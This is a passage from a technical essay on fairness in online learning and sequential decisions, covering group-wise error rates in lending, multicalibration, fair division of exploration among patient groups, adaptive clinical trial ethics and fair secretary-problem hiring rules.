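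The two predictors are now refuse-all and approve-all. During the first 1/101 of the run, everybody in group B defaults. A member of group A repays if the lender's probability of refusing that person is roughly 99 per cent or more, and defaults otherwise. Refuse-all makes no mistakes on these defaulters, so a lender that keeps its refusal probability below that threshold falls behind refuse-all at a constant rate. To keep its regret low, the lender therefore has to raise the probability above the threshold, and it then refuses almost every good borrower in group A.

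For the rest of the run everybody in group B repays and everybody in group A defaults. Approve-all is now right more than half the time, and to keep up with it the lender has to approve a good part of group B. The lender's false negative rate is about 99 per cent in group A and at most about 0.5/(1 − b) in group B, so the gap is at least about

(0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b)

If group A makes up a fifth of applicants, this is 36.5 percentage points.

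The error rate is less alarming than it looks because it may describe very few people. With b = 0.2, the construction guarantees only about 20 good borrowers in group A per million applicants. Blum and colleagues note that their result cannot extend to perfectly balanced groups and outcomes. They leave open which mixtures between the construction's and a perfectly balanced one would allow a group-aware lender to be fair.

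### Equal overall error rates

Fairness is easier to achieve if the constraint counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals alike. *Equalized error rates* requires the overall share of wrong decisions to be the same in each group. Blum and colleagues achieve this by running a separate copy of *multiplicative weights* for each group. This algorithm is a close variant of Hedge that multiplies weights by (1 − η)^loss, with a fixed learning rate η. Each copy learns only from its own group, and members of different groups may arrive in any order.

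The proof needs the learner to do no better than the best predictor, as well as no worse. Suppose d predictors start with weight 1 each. In every round their total weight shrinks by a fraction of about η times the learner's expected loss, so the final total reflects the learner's losses over the whole run. That total cannot be smaller than the best predictor's weight, or larger than d times that weight. If L* is the best predictor's loss in the group, this traps the learner's loss between

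(1 − 4η)L* and (1 + η)L* + (ln d)/η

Each predictor has the same error rate in both groups, so the best error rate is also the same in both. The learner's error rate in each group stays close to this best rate, so its error rates in the two groups are nearly equal.

With two predictors, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points if each group has about 10,000 people. With ten predictors, each group needs about 33,000. If the predictors' own error rates differ between groups by κ, the bound on the gap increases by κ.

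The table gives a rough calculation, for the 800 applicants from before, of what this guarantee does and doesn't provide. It assumes that multiplicative weights follows whichever predictor has made fewer mistakes so far, and that a fast-adapting learner switches as soon as conditions change.

| Method | Wrong decisions in group A | Wrong decisions in group B | Good borrowers missed in group A | Good borrowers missed in group B |
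|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner for everybody | 150 of 400 | 50 of 400 | 62.5% | 25% |
| Multiplicative weights for each group | 100 of 400 | 100 of 400 | 25% | 50% |
| A fast-adapting learner for each group | 100 of 400 | 50 of 400 | 25% | 25% |

With multiplicative weights, group B's learner makes no mistakes in the first half. But by then refuse-all has made 50 fewer mistakes than the scorer, and the learner keeps refusing good borrowers for another 67 applicants until the scorer catches up. These late mistakes cancel out the ones it avoided earlier. Total error rates end up equal at 25 per cent, but equalized odds still fails, this time to the disadvantage of group B.

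A fast-adapting learner drops refuse-all almost as soon as group B's applicants begin to repay, so it makes 50 mistakes in that group, fewer than either predictor. It gains nothing by switching in group A, where the scorer is better throughout. The total error rates are now 25 per cent in group A and 12.5 per cent in group B. Blum and colleagues proved that the gap can approach 50 percentage points for any method that performs nearly as well as the best sequence of predictors when that sequence switches once. In their proof, the predictor that the learner favours in group A always turns out to be wrong, while group B's outcomes follow a pattern that switches once.

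It also matters that each group has its own copy of the learner. Suppose applicants come in four equal blocks, from groups A, B, A and B, and the correct predictor is 1, 2, 2 and 1. Each predictor is right about half of each group. A single shared learner finds predictor 1 during the first block, then applies it to group B in the second, where it is wrong. By the third block the two predictors have been right equally often, so the learner quickly finds predictor 2 for group A, then wrongly applies it to group B in the fourth. It ends up wrong about almost nobody in group A and almost everybody in group B.

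### Reaching equality by serving one group worse

The last row of the table shows a problem with requiring equal error rates. The fast learner makes 50 fewer mistakes in group B than multiplicative weights and no more in group A, yet it violates the constraint. A lender could make the error rates equal again by learning more slowly about group B, but this would help no one.

Two groups can also have the same total error rate but opposite kinds of mistakes. Blum and colleagues imagine a racist organiser who admits every student from one ethnic group and rejects every student from another. If half of each group is qualified, the error rate is 50 per cent in both.

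Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, therefore give up equal error rates as the goal. They argue that it would be clearly wrong to deliberately treat majority patients worse when a hospital has too little data to treat minority patients well. They ask that each group receive decisions nearly as accurate as those of the best available predictor for that group. This goal suits cases in which a wrong approval also hurts the person approved, such as prescribing a drug that doesn't help or making a small loan that the borrower can't repay. They still see a use for comparing error rates where decision makers and the people they judge want different things, as in predictions of reoffending.

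Their standard also has a weakness, because it depends on which predictors exist. If the best available predictor misclassifies 10 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a lender can meet the standard with those error rates and has no reason to look for better data on group B. Comparing the two groups' error rates would at least reveal this problem, which seems a good reason to measure the gap, though not to close it by making more mistakes in group A.

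### Groups that overlap

People belong to several groups at once, such as those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. A lender could run one learner for every combination, but 20 yes-or-no characteristics would require more than a million learners. Blum and Lykouris instead use *sleeping experts*, which are predictors that are active only for some people. Each group has predictors that are active only for its members, and the lender's own predictors are active for everybody.

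An existing algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, then chooses among the predictors that are active for the current applicant. For each predictor it tracks R, the learner's loss minus the predictor's loss over the rounds in which that predictor was active, and C, the sum of the absolute differences. The chance of following a predictor is proportional to

½[Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1)], where Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)²/3C)

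A predictor with a clearly negative R gets no weight, while one that has consistently beaten the learner gains weight quickly. The regret within a group of T_g members is of order √(T_g ln N), where N is the total number of predictors, counting each group's copies separately. With 60 predictors, this is about 35 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, for the group of 300 people that Hedge's bound did not protect in the opening example.

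One-sided feedback weakens this guarantee considerably. Blum and Lykouris give three methods for handling it. With 10,000 applicants and five groups in total, the best of their bounds for this group is about 163. No method is best in every case, because one bound grows exponentially with the number of groups, another grows with the total number of applicants, and the third grows faster than the others with the size of the group.

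A group represented by its own adviser would gain little from leaving such a system, but it might gain from hiding a predictor. Blum and Lykouris describe a predictor that is perfect for half the population and always wrong for the other half. AdaNormalHedge evaluates predictors on their overall record, so it favours a mediocre one with a 20 per cent error rate. If the mediocre predictor were hidden, the overall error rate would fall from at least 15 per cent to about 10, because each half would then get the predictor that is more accurate for it.

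The guarantee also depends on counting every mistake equally. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. The 80 people who are only in A would all repay, the 80 who are only in B would all default, and half of the shared 20 would repay, but their files don't show which half. The average of group A's false positive and false negative rates is lowest if the lender refuses the shared members, because they include all ten of its defaulters. Group B's average is lowest if the lender approves them, because they include all ten of its good borrowers. Either group alone could have an average of about 5.6 per cent, but any single rule leaves at least one of them at 25 per cent or more. This happens even when all the data are available in advance, so the order of arrival is not the cause.

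### Predictions that match outcomes in every group

Many lenders want a probability of repayment, which they can use to set terms as well as to approve or decline. Such forecasts are *calibrated* if, among the applicants to whom the lender gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent repay. *Multicalibration* requires this within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, gave an efficient method that achieves it for any order of arrival. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into n buckets and works as follows:

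1. For every group and bucket, keep a running total V of outcomes minus forecasts, with 1 for a repayment and 0 for a default.
2. When an applicant arrives, compute a score for each bucket by adding up e^(ηV) − e^(−ηV) over the groups that the applicant belongs to. A positive score means that forecasts in this bucket have mostly been too low for people in these groups.
3. If every score is positive, forecast 1. If every score is negative, forecast 0.
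4. Otherwise find two neighbouring buckets whose scores have opposite signs, or where one score is zero. Choose at random between a forecast at their boundary and one just below it, with probabilities that make the expected score zero.
5. Observe the outcome and update the totals.

Suppose the bucket from 0.6 to 0.7 has a score of +3 and the bucket from 0.7 to 0.8 has a score of −1. The lender forecasts just under 0.7 with probability 1/4 and exactly 0.7 with probability 3/4. The two forecasts are nearly equal but count towards different buckets. Whether the applicant repays or defaults, the expected effects on the two buckets' errors almost cancel.

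With |G| groups, no total V should exceed about 2√(2T ln(2|G|n)) on average. For 20 groups, ten buckets and a million applicants, this bound is about 6,900. A group's average forecast in a bucket can then be off by about 3.5 percentage points if 200,000 of its members fall in that bucket, and by about 35 points if only 20,000 do, so the guarantee is weak for small groups.

More recent work uses a stricter measure, which sums each group's errors over all forecast values and takes the largest total. In May 2025, *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* achieved an error of order T^(2/3) by this measure, ignoring logarithmic factors. A version for lists of groups too long to go through one by one has an error of order T^(3/4).

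The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of error. Suppose a forecaster knows every applicant's true chance of repaying and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m, and chance variation in the outcomes adds about √(mT). With m = T^(1/3), both are of order T^(2/3), or about 464 for T = 10,000 applicants. In January 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof needs only three groups if membership may depend on the forecast, as in "people whose chances the lender overestimated". If membership depends only on the applicant's file, the proof needs a number of groups that grows slowly with T. With a small, fixed list of such groups, the lender can match the rate for plain calibration by running a separate forecaster for each combination of groups.

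Calibration without groups is slightly easier. Dagan and colleagues showed in 2025 that its error can grow more slowly than T^(2/3), and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, followed with an efficient forecaster. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026) put the exponent at about 0.66294. For 10,000 applicants, this would reduce the bound from 464 to about 448, ignoring constants, so the improvement matters more for theory than for lending.

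*A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) gives a test for whether long-run fairness goals are compatible when files arrive at random but outcomes are arbitrary. They are compatible if and only if, for every fixed way of generating outcomes, a lender who knew it in advance could meet them all on average. Plain calibration and demographic parity are compatible, because the lender can predict the overall repayment rate for everyone. Calibration within each group usually conflicts with parity. If the lender cannot see the group, and group membership affects repayment only through the file, then in the worst case the calibration error and the parity gap must add up to at least the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of files. When that distance is 0.3, a lender that limits the parity gap to 0.1 may have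 to accept a calibration error of 0.2.

### Whether an arbitrary order is a realistic worry

A lender can't safely assume that loan applicants arrive in random order, even if nobody chooses the order to cause errors. Blum and colleagues point out that repayment depends on the economy and on earlier loans. Gupta and colleagues describe doctors making forecasts early in a pandemic, when the disease keeps reaching new populations and treatment keeps improving. Both the patients and their chances of recovery then change within weeks.

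Blum and colleagues' two-phase example needs only one such change, with random arrivals before and after it. A recession in the industry where most of group B works, followed by a recovery, could produce something similar. The size of the change is less realistic, since group B goes from nobody repaying to everybody repaying. If its repayment rate rose from 25 to 75 per cent instead, and the scorer erred slightly more than 37.5 per cent of the time, the same reasoning would give false negative rates of about 69 per cent in group A and 53 per cent in group B, still a gap of 16 points. But if the scorer erred only 25 per cent of the time, the lender would use it from the start and there would be no gap. The harm depends on both a large shift and predictors that perform about equally well before it.

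The example for lenders that can see the group is harder to find in practice, because it requires an applicant's repayment to depend on how likely the lender was to refuse them. Applicants who study the lender's rule might create this dependence, but a recession would not.

Methods that adapt to the difficulty of the data don't require settling the question in advance. The method in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single forecast value and adds finer ones only where the lender has already used a value many times. In the worst case, the error is still of order T^(2/3). Without groups, it falls to order √T if repayment chances stay constant, and to order √(JT) if they change at most J − 1 times. For 10,000 applicants and three changes, that is about 200 instead of 464, ignoring constants and logarithms. With groups, the improvement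 depends on how well the listed groups capture the differences in repayment. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) extends the approach to more than two outcomes, so a lender could forecast late payment separately from default.

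## Who bears the cost of experimentation

Some wrong decisions result from deliberate experimentation. A hospital that does not yet know which of two drugs works better gives some patients the worse one, and later patients benefit from what it learns. Experimentation can fill gaps in the data about a neglected group, but some people have to receive the experimental decisions, and total regret does not show who they are.

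Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, measure the burden with *group regret*, the part of the regret that falls on one group's members. If aₜ* is the best arm available to the person in round t and aₜ is the arm they get, group g's regret is

R_g(T) = E[Σₜ (μ(aₜ*) − μ(aₜ))], summed over the rounds in which a member of g arrives

Group regret, like Blum and Lykouris's standard of accuracy within each group, makes most sense when the people affected want the same result as the decision maker. It therefore suits medicine better than lending, where the regret from a default is the money the lender loses.

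### How a majority can make a minority worse off

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that more data from a larger group can hurt a small group as well as help it.

In their example, a navigation service sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges, without knowing which is faster. Of 10,000 drivers, about 9,500 are in the majority and can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, about 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach either. The service uses LinUCB, a version of UCB1 for options with features, which favours options it has little data on.

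If the service handles everybody, it soon has far more data on the top bridge, so it sends the 25 drivers who have a choice to the bottom one. If it handles only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends them to the top one. The majority's presence makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is faster, an effect Raghavan and colleagues call a negative *group externality*. It helps the minority when the bottom bridge is faster.

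In their theorem, the bridges differ by 1/√T in average reward. The minority's regret stays constant in the favourable case and grows as √T in the unfavourable one. No algorithm can always come close to the better of the two, because a difference of 1/√T is too small to detect reliably in T rounds. The harm is small, though. With 10,000 drivers the difference is 0.01, so the 25 drivers together lose at most 0.25 units, about half the value of a single trip.

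Baek and Farias object that the example depends on a fixed horizon, since it holds for larger T only if the bridges become more alike. If the bridges stay the same while more drivers arrive, the service eventually learns which is faster, with almost no regret, because drivers without a choice keep supplying data on both. Ignoring any regret that grows more slowly than log T, the majority's presence can then only help the minority. This result applies to the long run, not to the people who arrive before then. Detecting a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 trips over each bridge, and a hospital may never have that many patients.

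Raghavan and colleagues also found conditions under which the harm nearly disappears. The service has to stop exploring and follow a *greedy* rule, which always picks the option that looks best on the data so far. Such a rule can permanently abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. But if the features of every option vary randomly from person to person, and expected reward is a linear function of them, enough varied data can replace deliberate experiments. For example, if one option's features lie halfway between those of two others, averaging the results of those two gives an estimate of its reward. This doesn't work in the bridge example, because a trip over one bridge gives no information about the other.

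When the data vary in this way, the greedy rule's minority regret is at most Y times the lowest that any algorithm could achieve, with or without the majority, plus a term that hardly grows with T. Y, the number of rounds between updates, must be at least 1/ρ² times some logarithmic factors, where ρ is the standard deviation of the random variation. When ρ = 0.1, Y is more than 100, so the guarantee is weak for a small group. However, a greedy rule never gives anyone an option that looks worse in order to help later people.

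### Why the group with the worst options does the exploring

When data are less varied, somebody has to explore, and the arrangement with the smallest total loss may leave all the exploring to one group. Baek and Farias's simplest case has two groups of equal size and three arms. Suppose arm 1 is a new drug that both groups can take, arm 2 is group A's standard drug and arm 3 is group B's. The hospital knows that the standard drugs have average benefits of 0.5 and 0.7. The new drug's average benefit is 0, but the hospital has to learn this from results with a standard deviation of 1.

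Giving the new drug to a patient in group A loses 0.5, and giving it to one in group B loses 0.7. Group A needs more evidence because a gap of 0.5 is harder to detect than a gap of 0.7. Any policy that keeps regret low on every problem of this kind must try an inferior arm about 2 ln T / Δ² times in the long run, where Δ is its gap to the group's best arm. This is 8 ln T trials for group A and about 4.1 ln T for group B. Total regret is lowest if group A does all 8 ln T trials, in which case group B needs none of its own.

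An ordinary UCB algorithm produces this arrangement without anybody intending it. Its upper estimate for the new drug rises slowly while nobody takes it. Once the estimate passes 0.5, the next patient from group A gets the drug and the estimate falls again. It therefore almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which a patient from group B would get the drug.

Baek and Farias proved that if one group's best option is clearly worse than every other group's, then in the long run that group gains nothing from sharing data under any policy with the least total regret. In the example, group A has the poorer standard drug and also does all the experimenting, while group B gets the knowledge without experimenting.

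Sharing data does not always create a conflict. If the new drug were worth 0.6, group A's patients would take it for their own good, and group B would learn from their results without making anyone worse off.

### Bargaining over exploration

To decide what a fair division would be, Baek and Farias treat the groups as parties to a bargain. In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Here it is the regret each group would have if it learned alone, from its own members' results. A group's gain is the amount by which pooling the data reduces that regret. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently

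Σ log(regret alone − regret with pooled data), summed over the groups

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the groups' gains. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, which is the worst possible score, and the policy with the least total regret gets this score. Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four axioms: nobody can gain without someone else losing, parties in identical positions get the same, the units of measurement don't affect the outcome, and neither does removing options that nobody chose. Moving some exploration from one group to another is an improvement if it raises one group's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

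The table shows long-run regret in the three-drug example. To get totals, multiply by ln T, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 patients.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Least total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

The Nash solution moves about a quarter of the exploration to group B. Baek and Farias's algorithm, Proportionally Fair UCB or PF-UCB, works towards this division while it is still learning:

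1. For each group, find the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. From the estimates so far, compute how the Nash solution would divide the trials of each inferior arm between the groups.
3. When a patient arrives, look for an available arm from step 1 on which the patient's group has not exceeded its share of the trials. If there is one, use it.
4. Otherwise, use the arm with the best average so far.

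In simulations of the example, averaged over 500 runs of 3,000 rounds each, group B almost stopped exploring after about 200 rounds under the ordinary UCB algorithm. Under PF-UCB, group B kept exploring, and total regret was 4.7 per cent higher than under ordinary UCB.

Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the savings from pooling that the Nash solution gives up. In the table, pooling can save up to 2.86 and the Nash solution saves 2.45, so the price is 14 per cent. With G groups, the price is at most

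1 − r(2√G − 1)/G

The ratio r is based on the most that each group could gain without leaving any other group worse off than it would be alone. It is the smallest of these gains divided by the largest. When r is 1, the upper bound on the price of fairness is 9 per cent for two groups, 25 per cent for four and 81 per cent for 100. In the example, r is 0.71 and the bound is 35 per cent, well above the actual price. When Baek and Farias generated problems in which each group had a 50 per cent chance of access to each arm, the median price fell from 7.3 per cent with three groups to 1.5 per cent with 50. In another set of problems, where one group had access to every arm, it rose from 33 to 52 per cent.

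These long-run formulas depend on the drugs but not on group size, so they don't reflect how few people a group's regret may be spread across. Suppose group A makes up 500 of 10,000 patients. If the formulas already held at 10,000 patients, about 55 of the 500 in group A would get the inferior drug under the Nash solution, compared with 19 of the 9,500 in group B.

### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. The task was to choose a low, medium or high dose based on a few features, such as weight and two genetic variants. The regrets below were calculated from the long-run formulas, not measured in a trial.

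| Group | Learning alone | Least total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Under the policy with the least total regret, race C bears 90 per cent of the regret and gains only 7.6 from pooling, while race B gains 69.2. The Nash solution raises race C's gain to 24.6 and lowers race B's to 49.4, and the total gain falls by 0.8 per cent. When the groups are defined by age, the Nash solution raises the gain of the under-70s by 18 per cent, from 13.1 to 15.4, and lowers the older group's gain by 11 per cent. The total gain falls by 5.7 per cent.

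Baek and Farias attribute the smaller effect for age to the model's use of age as a feature. Unlike patients of different races, patients from different age groups could not have identical records, so results from one age group were less informative about the other.

The Nash solution does not equalize regret. Race A bears none, and race C still bears 68 per cent. Race C would have done badly alone, so it can gain a lot from pooling and still bear most of the regret. A group with poor prospects on its own bargains from a weak position, which is a reason to doubt that the disagreement point is a neutral baseline. Baek and Farias accept that unequal access to arms may be unfair, but they treat it as a separate problem because it would remain even if the hospital knew everything about the drugs.

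### Protecting the worst-off group or the worst-off person

*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) ignores the disagreement point and minimises the regret of whichever group has the most. In the three-drug example, this would give each group a regret of 2.33 and raise the total to 4.67.

Col-UCB is an algorithm for a model in which every group picks an arm in every round and all groups see all the results. It first tries every arm a minimum number of times. It then keeps a list of arms that might still be best for some group and uses a linear program to divide further trials of them among the groups. The program limits each group's expected loss per round, so groups with a much better alternative explore less. This limit tightens as data accumulate. In the worst case, the worst-off group's regret is within a factor of order log² T of the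 lowest possible.

The benefit depends on how many arms the groups share. With 25 groups, ten arms per group and 10,000 rounds, the worst group's regret is about 316 if no two groups share an arm and about 63 if they all have the same ten, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Without a disagreement point, however, cooperation can leave a group worse off than learning alone. If group B's standard drug were worth 0.9 instead of 0.7, equalizing regret would give each group a regret of 2.57, but group B's regret would be only 2.22 if it learned alone. Nash bargaining never leaves a group worse off than learning alone when an arrangement exists that benefits every group.

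Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, do without groups and consider each person in the order they arrive. If Eₜ is the expected reward of the person in round t, *Nash regret* is

μ* − (E₁ × E₂ × … × E_T)^(1/T)

Nash regret replaces the ordinary average of people's expected benefits with the geometric mean, which falls when losses are concentrated on a few people. Two patients with expected benefits of 0.5 each have a geometric mean of 0.5, while benefits of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3. Average regret is the same in both cases, so it can be low even if a hospital tests its drugs carelessly on the first patients.

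Barman and colleagues' algorithm starts by choosing among the k drugs at random, then picks the drug with the highest value of μ̄ + 4√(μ̄ ln T / n), where μ̄ is the drug's average result over n uses. If the hospital instead tried the drugs in a fixed order, one patient would be certain to get the worst drug, and if that drug were worthless, the product of the patients' expected benefits would be zero. With a random choice, every patient can expect at least 1/k of the best drug's benefit. A refined version of the algorithm has Nash regret of order √(k log T / T), which is nearly the best possible even for average regret. They also show that ordinary UCB gives no meaningful guarantee on Nash regret.

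At a realistic size of two drugs and 10,000 patients, the basic algorithm's formula sets the random phase at about 8,250 patients. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) shows that ordinary UCB achieves a similar rate after a short random phase whose length depends on the results. The same method also works for a family of averages with a parameter p, where p = 1 is the ordinary average, p = 0 is the geometric mean, and lower values give more weight to the worst-off.

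Barman and colleagues' measure takes the geometric mean of patients' expected outcomes, which can conceal unequal results. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a drug worth 1 and which gets one worth 0.1. Each can expect 0.55, so the measure is 0.55, but the geometric mean of what they actually get is about 0.32 however the coin lands. Ghosh (2026) argues in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* that a clinical trial happens only once, and therefore computes the geometric mean within each run. Ghosh's algorithm achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors, but only if every drug is worth more than zero. Otherwise, one patient who gets a worthless drug reduces the whole run's score to zero. Both measures depend on where the scale starts, and many health outcomes have no natural zero.

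The next table compares two policies for four patients, each of whom would get a benefit of 1 from the best drug. If the groups learned alone, group A's regret would be 1.2 and group B's 0.8.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of group A's first and second patient | 0.8 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Regret of group B's first and second patient | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Total regret (lower is better) | **1.0** | 1.2 |
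| Product of the groups' gains (higher is better) | **0.24** | 0.12 |
| Regret of the worst-off group (lower is better) | 0.8 | **0.6** |
| Nash regret over individuals (lower is better) | 0.37 | **0.30** |

X does better than Y under Nash bargaining but worse under the other two fairness objectives. Worst-group regret and Nash regret over individuals can also give different rankings. If X divided group A's 0.8 equally between the group's two patients, X's Nash regret would fall to 0.27, below Y's, although neither group's total would change.

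### Adaptive clinical trials

Medical researchers face these choices in *response-adaptive randomization*, where new patients get better odds of receiving the treatment that has done better so far. Suppose a trial gives its first 200 patients a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug. The drug does well, so the next 200 have an 80 per cent chance. If the drug really is better, about 140 patients get the inferior treatment, compared with about 200 in a trial that keeps the odds equal, and the whole reduction is among the second 200 patients.

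The usual justification for randomizing patients is *equipoise*, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. On one account the individual investigator must be uncertain, while *clinical equipoise* requires only honest disagreement among experts. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes the objection that unequal odds of assignment imply one treatment is preferred, which makes it unethical to give anyone the other. The statistician Colin Begg called the practice "explicitly unethical" in 2026. But equipoise can also be used to argue for adaptation. On one reading in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the first results that favour a treatment disturb equipoise, and researchers then have a duty to raise the odds of receiving it.

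Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply to Begg that equipoise never required opinion to be evenly divided. They argue that if 40 per cent of experts would prescribe a treatment in ordinary practice, it cannot be wrong to give trial participants some chance of receiving it. This is a good answer to the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. But once no reasonable minority of experts would still prescribe a treatment, even a small chance of receiving it needs another defence.

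Ethics board members have disagreed about whether trials may give participants unequal odds of receiving each treatment. In a 2018 survey, *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization*, 58 members were sceptical of unequal odds whatever the reason, 44 accepted them only for methodological or safety reasons, and 46 accepted them for any reason.

Another objection is that adaptive trials use early patients as a means to help later ones. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* points out that this concern applies to trials in general. A trial tests whether a drug benefits participants, so that benefit can't be counted in advance, and benefits to future patients have to justify the risks. Adaptation adds a difference between participants because those who come first get the worst terms, as with cautious exploration in lending. Yet the first 200 patients in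 the example have the same odds as they would in a fixed trial, so adaptation doesn't make them worse off. Their complaint is stronger if they joined because they thought an adaptive trial would favour them, or if they were too ill to wait for better odds.

In *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed trials also need an ethical justification. If researchers underestimate how much results vary, a fixed trial may end with too few patients to answer its question, and everyone in it will have taken a risk for nothing. A planned adjustment to the trial's size could prevent this without changing anyone's chance of receiving each treatment.

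Regulators also worry that an adaptive trial may give the wrong answer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its June 2025 draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, recognises that response-adaptive randomization can expose fewer people to an inferior treatment, but warns that changes over time can produce false results. Suppose the new drug in the 400-patient trial has no effect, but better general care raises the recovery rate from 40 per cent in the first half to 60 per cent in the second. The new drug's group has 100 early and 160 late patients, so 52 per cent recover, compared with 46 per cent of the control group, which has 100 early and 40 late patients.

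Under the draft, researchers should fix and justify the procedure in advance and show how they will control false positives. One way is to change the odds of receiving each treatment only once or a few times, and combine the results from each stage using weights chosen beforehand. The draft discourages rules with no randomness, such as repeating a treatment after each success and switching after each failure. Its section on allocation does not discuss how to divide the burden between groups of patients. Statisticians at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge responded that every part of a trial's design must give priority to patient welfare and good evidence.

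ICH did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting, and existing regional guidance remains valid until it adopts a final version. The next meeting is scheduled for 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

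## Limited places and decisions that cannot be reversed

A hospital that knows exactly whom a drug will help can still run out of it. When places are scarce, accepting one person takes a place from someone who may not have arrived yet. This creates unfairness even if every estimate is right, because someone who would certainly get a place on one day may arrive too late on another.

### Why the first 37 per cent have no chance

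The standard model is the *secretary problem*. An employer has one job to fill and interviews n candidates in random order. After each interview, it knows only how the candidate ranks among those seen so far, and it must hire or reject them immediately. The employer succeeds only if it hires the best of all n candidates.

Suppose the employer rejects the first t candidates and then hires the first one who is better than everybody before. The best candidate is equally likely to be at any position s. If s comes after t, the employer hires that candidate only if it has not already hired somebody else, which means that the best of the first s − 1 candidates must have been among the t it rejected. This has probability t/(s − 1), so the overall chance of success is

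(t/n) · Σ 1/(s − 1), with s running from t + 1 to n

For large n, the chance of success is close to x ln(1/x), where x = t/n. The slope, ln(1/x) − 1, is zero at x = 1/e (about 0.37), where the chance of success is also 1/e. *Secretary problem* (2018) credits this result to Dynkin, who published it in 1963.

With 100 candidates, the first 37 have no chance of the job, however good they are. The chance is 2.6 per cent for the 38th and falls to 0.37 per cent for the 100th. If the employer draws lots for the order, everyone has the same chance before the draw. But candidates who know the rule and draw one of the first 37 places have no reason to turn up, and the rule doesn't work without them.

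### Equal chances at every position

In 2010, Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming*, looked for the best rule that gives every position the same chance. They described hiring rules with a linear program. In the version they used for auctions, pᵢ is the chance that the employer hires the candidate at position i, and fᵢ is the chance that it does so if that candidate is the best of all. Every rule must satisfy

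fᵢ ≤ i·pᵢ and fᵢ ≤ 1 − (p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

The first limit holds because the employer cannot yet tell whether the best candidate so far is the best overall, and the i-th candidate is the best so far with probability 1/i. The second holds because the employer can hire the i-th candidate only if the job is still open. The chance of hiring the best candidate is the average of the fᵢ. A fairness condition just adds another constraint to the program.

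If the probability pᵢ of hiring the ith candidate must be the same for every i, the solution for large n is pᵢ = 1/(√2·n), and the employer hires the best candidate with probability 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3 per cent. With 100 candidates, if the job is still open at the 50th and that candidate is the best so far, the employer hires them with probability 54 per cent. From the 72nd candidate onwards, the employer sometimes has to hire people it knows are not the best. If the job is still open at the 100th candidate, they get it if they rank first or second, and have a 36 per cent chance if they rank third.

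The companion paper *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, by the same three researchers, requires only that the chance of being chosen never rises from one position to the next. Its example is a car seller who must answer each bid immediately. Under the 37 per cent rule, early bidders would do better to wait, but if chances never rise, nobody gains by waiting. The table gives the chances by position for 100 candidates.

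| Rule | Hires the best (large n) | 1st candidate | 50th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the first 37 per cent | 36.8% | 0 | 1.5% | 0.37% |
| Chances never rise | 30.3% | 0.82% | 0.82% | 0.31% |
| Equal chances | 29.3% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Most of the loss comes from giving early candidates any real chance, and full equality adds only one more percentage point. The equal-chance rule gives every position in the order the same chance, but candidates of the same quality can still have different chances depending on when they come. The best candidate has a 0.7 per cent chance of the job if they come first, 50 per cent if they come 71st and 30 per cent if they come last.

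### Groups without a common scale

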